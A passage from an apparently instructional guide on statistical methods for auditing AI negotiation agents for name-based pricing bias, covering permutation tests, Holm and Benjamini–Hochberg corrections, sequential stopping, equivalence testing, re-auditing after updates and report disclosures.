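The average range within scenarios can't be used as the test statistic. Shuffling never changes the highest or lowest price in a scenario, so the average range would be the same after every shuffle and the p-value would always be 1.

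The range of averages and the spread within scenarios can lead to different conclusions. In two AgentFairBench combinations, both with Llama, scores for the same profile differed more than expected from noise, but no group did consistently better. A laptop agent could similarly favor Greg in half the scenarios and Jamal in the other half, leaving their average prices equal. In the four hiring combinations, the differences were small but followed a consistent order.

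With two conditions, shuffling amounts to randomly reversing the sign of each scenario's difference. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* tested its main result this way, treating its 12 scenarios as the observations instead of its 430 valid negotiations. Korean had the higher deal rate in 11 scenarios, and one was a tie. If language made no difference, the chance of all 11 differences having the same sign would be 2 / 2^11, or about 0.001. Correcting for four tests raises this p-value to 0.0039. With five scenarios, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.0625, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

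### Many comparisons

Six groups make 15 pairs. With five outcomes, that gives 75 comparisons, and about four will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The auditor should choose one main outcome and a few main comparisons before seeing the results, and treat everything else as exploratory.

For the main comparisons, *Holm's method* limits the chance of any false alarm. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 4, the next below 0.05 / 3, and so on, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. For a larger exploratory set, the *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

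How an interval is calculated can matter as much as the correction for multiple tests. In the English–Korean experiment, the 95% interval for how much more a seller's urgency mattered in Korean ran from 0.9 to 32.9 percentage points, which suggests a real effect. But the exact test gave a p-value of 0.113, which Holm's method left unchanged because it was the largest of the four. The interval came from resampling 12 scenarios, and intervals based on so few can be too narrow.

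Writing the analysis plan in advance, ideally in a public registry, prevents the auditor from choosing the analysis that gives the most interesting answer. Morla and colleagues had a plan but changed which results counted as separate tests after noticing that some used overlapping data. Their reason was sound, and they disclosed the effect of the change. Four results survived under the new rule, six under the original and three under a stricter correction.

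An auditor can also run an exploratory study first and a confirmatory study later. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* began with 6,000 open-ended questions that stated the user's gender, then followed up with a preregistered study of 80,000 queries. The second study used names and a ranking task instead, so it tested the same idea under new conditions but was not an exact replication. An auditor who uses simulated sales to choose names for a larger test can preregister that test and run it on new scenarios.

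### When to stop a costly audit

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no effect. An auditor who pays for each negotiation will be tempted to do this and stop once the results are significant.

They use a method that works like a series of bets and lets the auditor stop at any time. In the laptop audit, the auditor could start with a score of 1 and look at one matched pair at a time, skipping ties. The score goes up by 20% if Jamal paid more and down by 20% if Greg paid more. If names don't matter, each outcome is equally likely and the score stays at 1 on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the auditor can stop and report a gap as soon as the score reaches 20.

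With the earlier $15 gap and a correlation of 0.5, Jamal would pay more in about 60% of pairs, and the score would take about 150 pairs on average to reach 20. That is more than the fixed design's 126, partly because the score doesn't depend on how much more he paid. A larger gap would end the audit much sooner. To look for bias in either direction, the auditor can keep a second score for bets that Greg pays more, and stop when either score reaches 40.

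Zhou and colleagues developed a test to find groups of cases in which an AI system performs below a required standard, and it sometimes needed only 20 observations. An audit still needs a limit on the number of queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) found that when the true gap was close to the tolerated limit, audits often used all their queries without reaching a conclusion. The auditor should report such a result as inconclusive.

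### Claims of no difference

Suppose an audit finds that Jamal pays $3 more than the other buyer, with a standard error of $5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −$7 to $13, so the difference is not statistically significant. It would be wrong to report that the agent treats both buyers equally, because the data are also consistent with a $12 gap. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes the same mistake in claims that compressing a model does not change its performance.

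To support a claim of no meaningful difference, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the margin and one to rule out a gap below its negative. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between those two limits.

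In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −$5 to $11, so the audit has not shown equivalence within a margin of $10. The auditor can also report the smallest margin that would pass, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about their own computation. In the example, that margin is $3 + 1.645 × $5, or about $11.20. Readers can then decide whether a gap of that size is acceptable.

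Showing equivalence can take more data than finding a gap. If the true gap is zero and the correlation is 0.5, 80% power requires about 137 matched pairs for an equivalence margin of $15 and about 308 for a margin of $10.

The margin should depend on the harm to buyers. *Relative Bias* (2025) bases its margin on how much a set of baseline models vary, which is useful for spotting an unusual model. In a discrimination audit, however, this would allow larger gaps whenever the comparison agents varied more. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) fixes a margin and also gives results for two wider ones, which is good practice when people may disagree about how large a difference matters.

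Very large audits have the opposite problem, because they can detect gaps smaller than the margin. With 10,000 matched pairs and the same variation, the standard error is $0.60, so a $2 gap is clearly significant. When a gap is both real and smaller than the margin, the report should state both facts.

### Repeating the audit after an update

A passed audit can become outdated when the company changes the model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that when copies of the same Qwen model bargained with each other, the buyer's average share ranged from 53% to 91% across weaker and stronger models in the family. Changing the model can therefore shift bargaining outcomes by much more than a typical identity gap.

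NIST (2026) reviewed how organizations monitor AI systems after release and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods, so auditors have no settled procedure. A reasonable procedure is to keep a private set of scenarios, rerun it after each important change to the model, instructions, memory or tools, and add some new scenarios each time. If the old model is still available, the auditor should run both versions in the same week, so that changes elsewhere in the system do not look like effects of the update.

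Comparing two gaps takes more data than measuring one. If an update removed a $15 gap, the auditor would need about 250 matched pairs per version to detect the change with 80% power. Finding a significant gap before the update and a nonsignificant one after it does not show that the gap shrank.

### What a report must disclose

- The exact model version, the dates of the runs, and the agent's instructions, memory, tools and temperature. Morla and colleagues could record only the product tier for some of their runs because the software did not reveal the version.
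- Every identity cue, when and where the agent saw it, and the results of any belief check.
- How the counterparts worked, including their price limits, rules for leaving and any model behind them.
- Which comparison the audit made: fixed-script effect, total effect or one-turn replay.
- The main outcome, how the auditor counted breakdowns and loss-making deals, and the deal rate under each name.
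- The number of scenarios, repeats and episodes, and which of these the tests treated as independent.
- The noise floor, with the same number of groups as the comparison.
- The smallest gap the audit could reliably detect, and the size and confidence interval of the gap it found.
- All groups and outcomes tested, the correction for multiple tests, and results that were not significant.
- The plan written in advance, every later change to it, and the effect of each change on the results.
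- The stopping rule, the maximum budget and how often the auditor looked at the data.
- The margin behind any claim of no difference, and the reason for choosing it.
- Failed runs, excluded episodes and dropouts, counted separately for each name.
- Who or what rated the messages, whether the rater could see the names, and how well the ratings agreed with human judgments.
- The transcripts and analysis code, with real people's personal details removed, and who paid for the audit.
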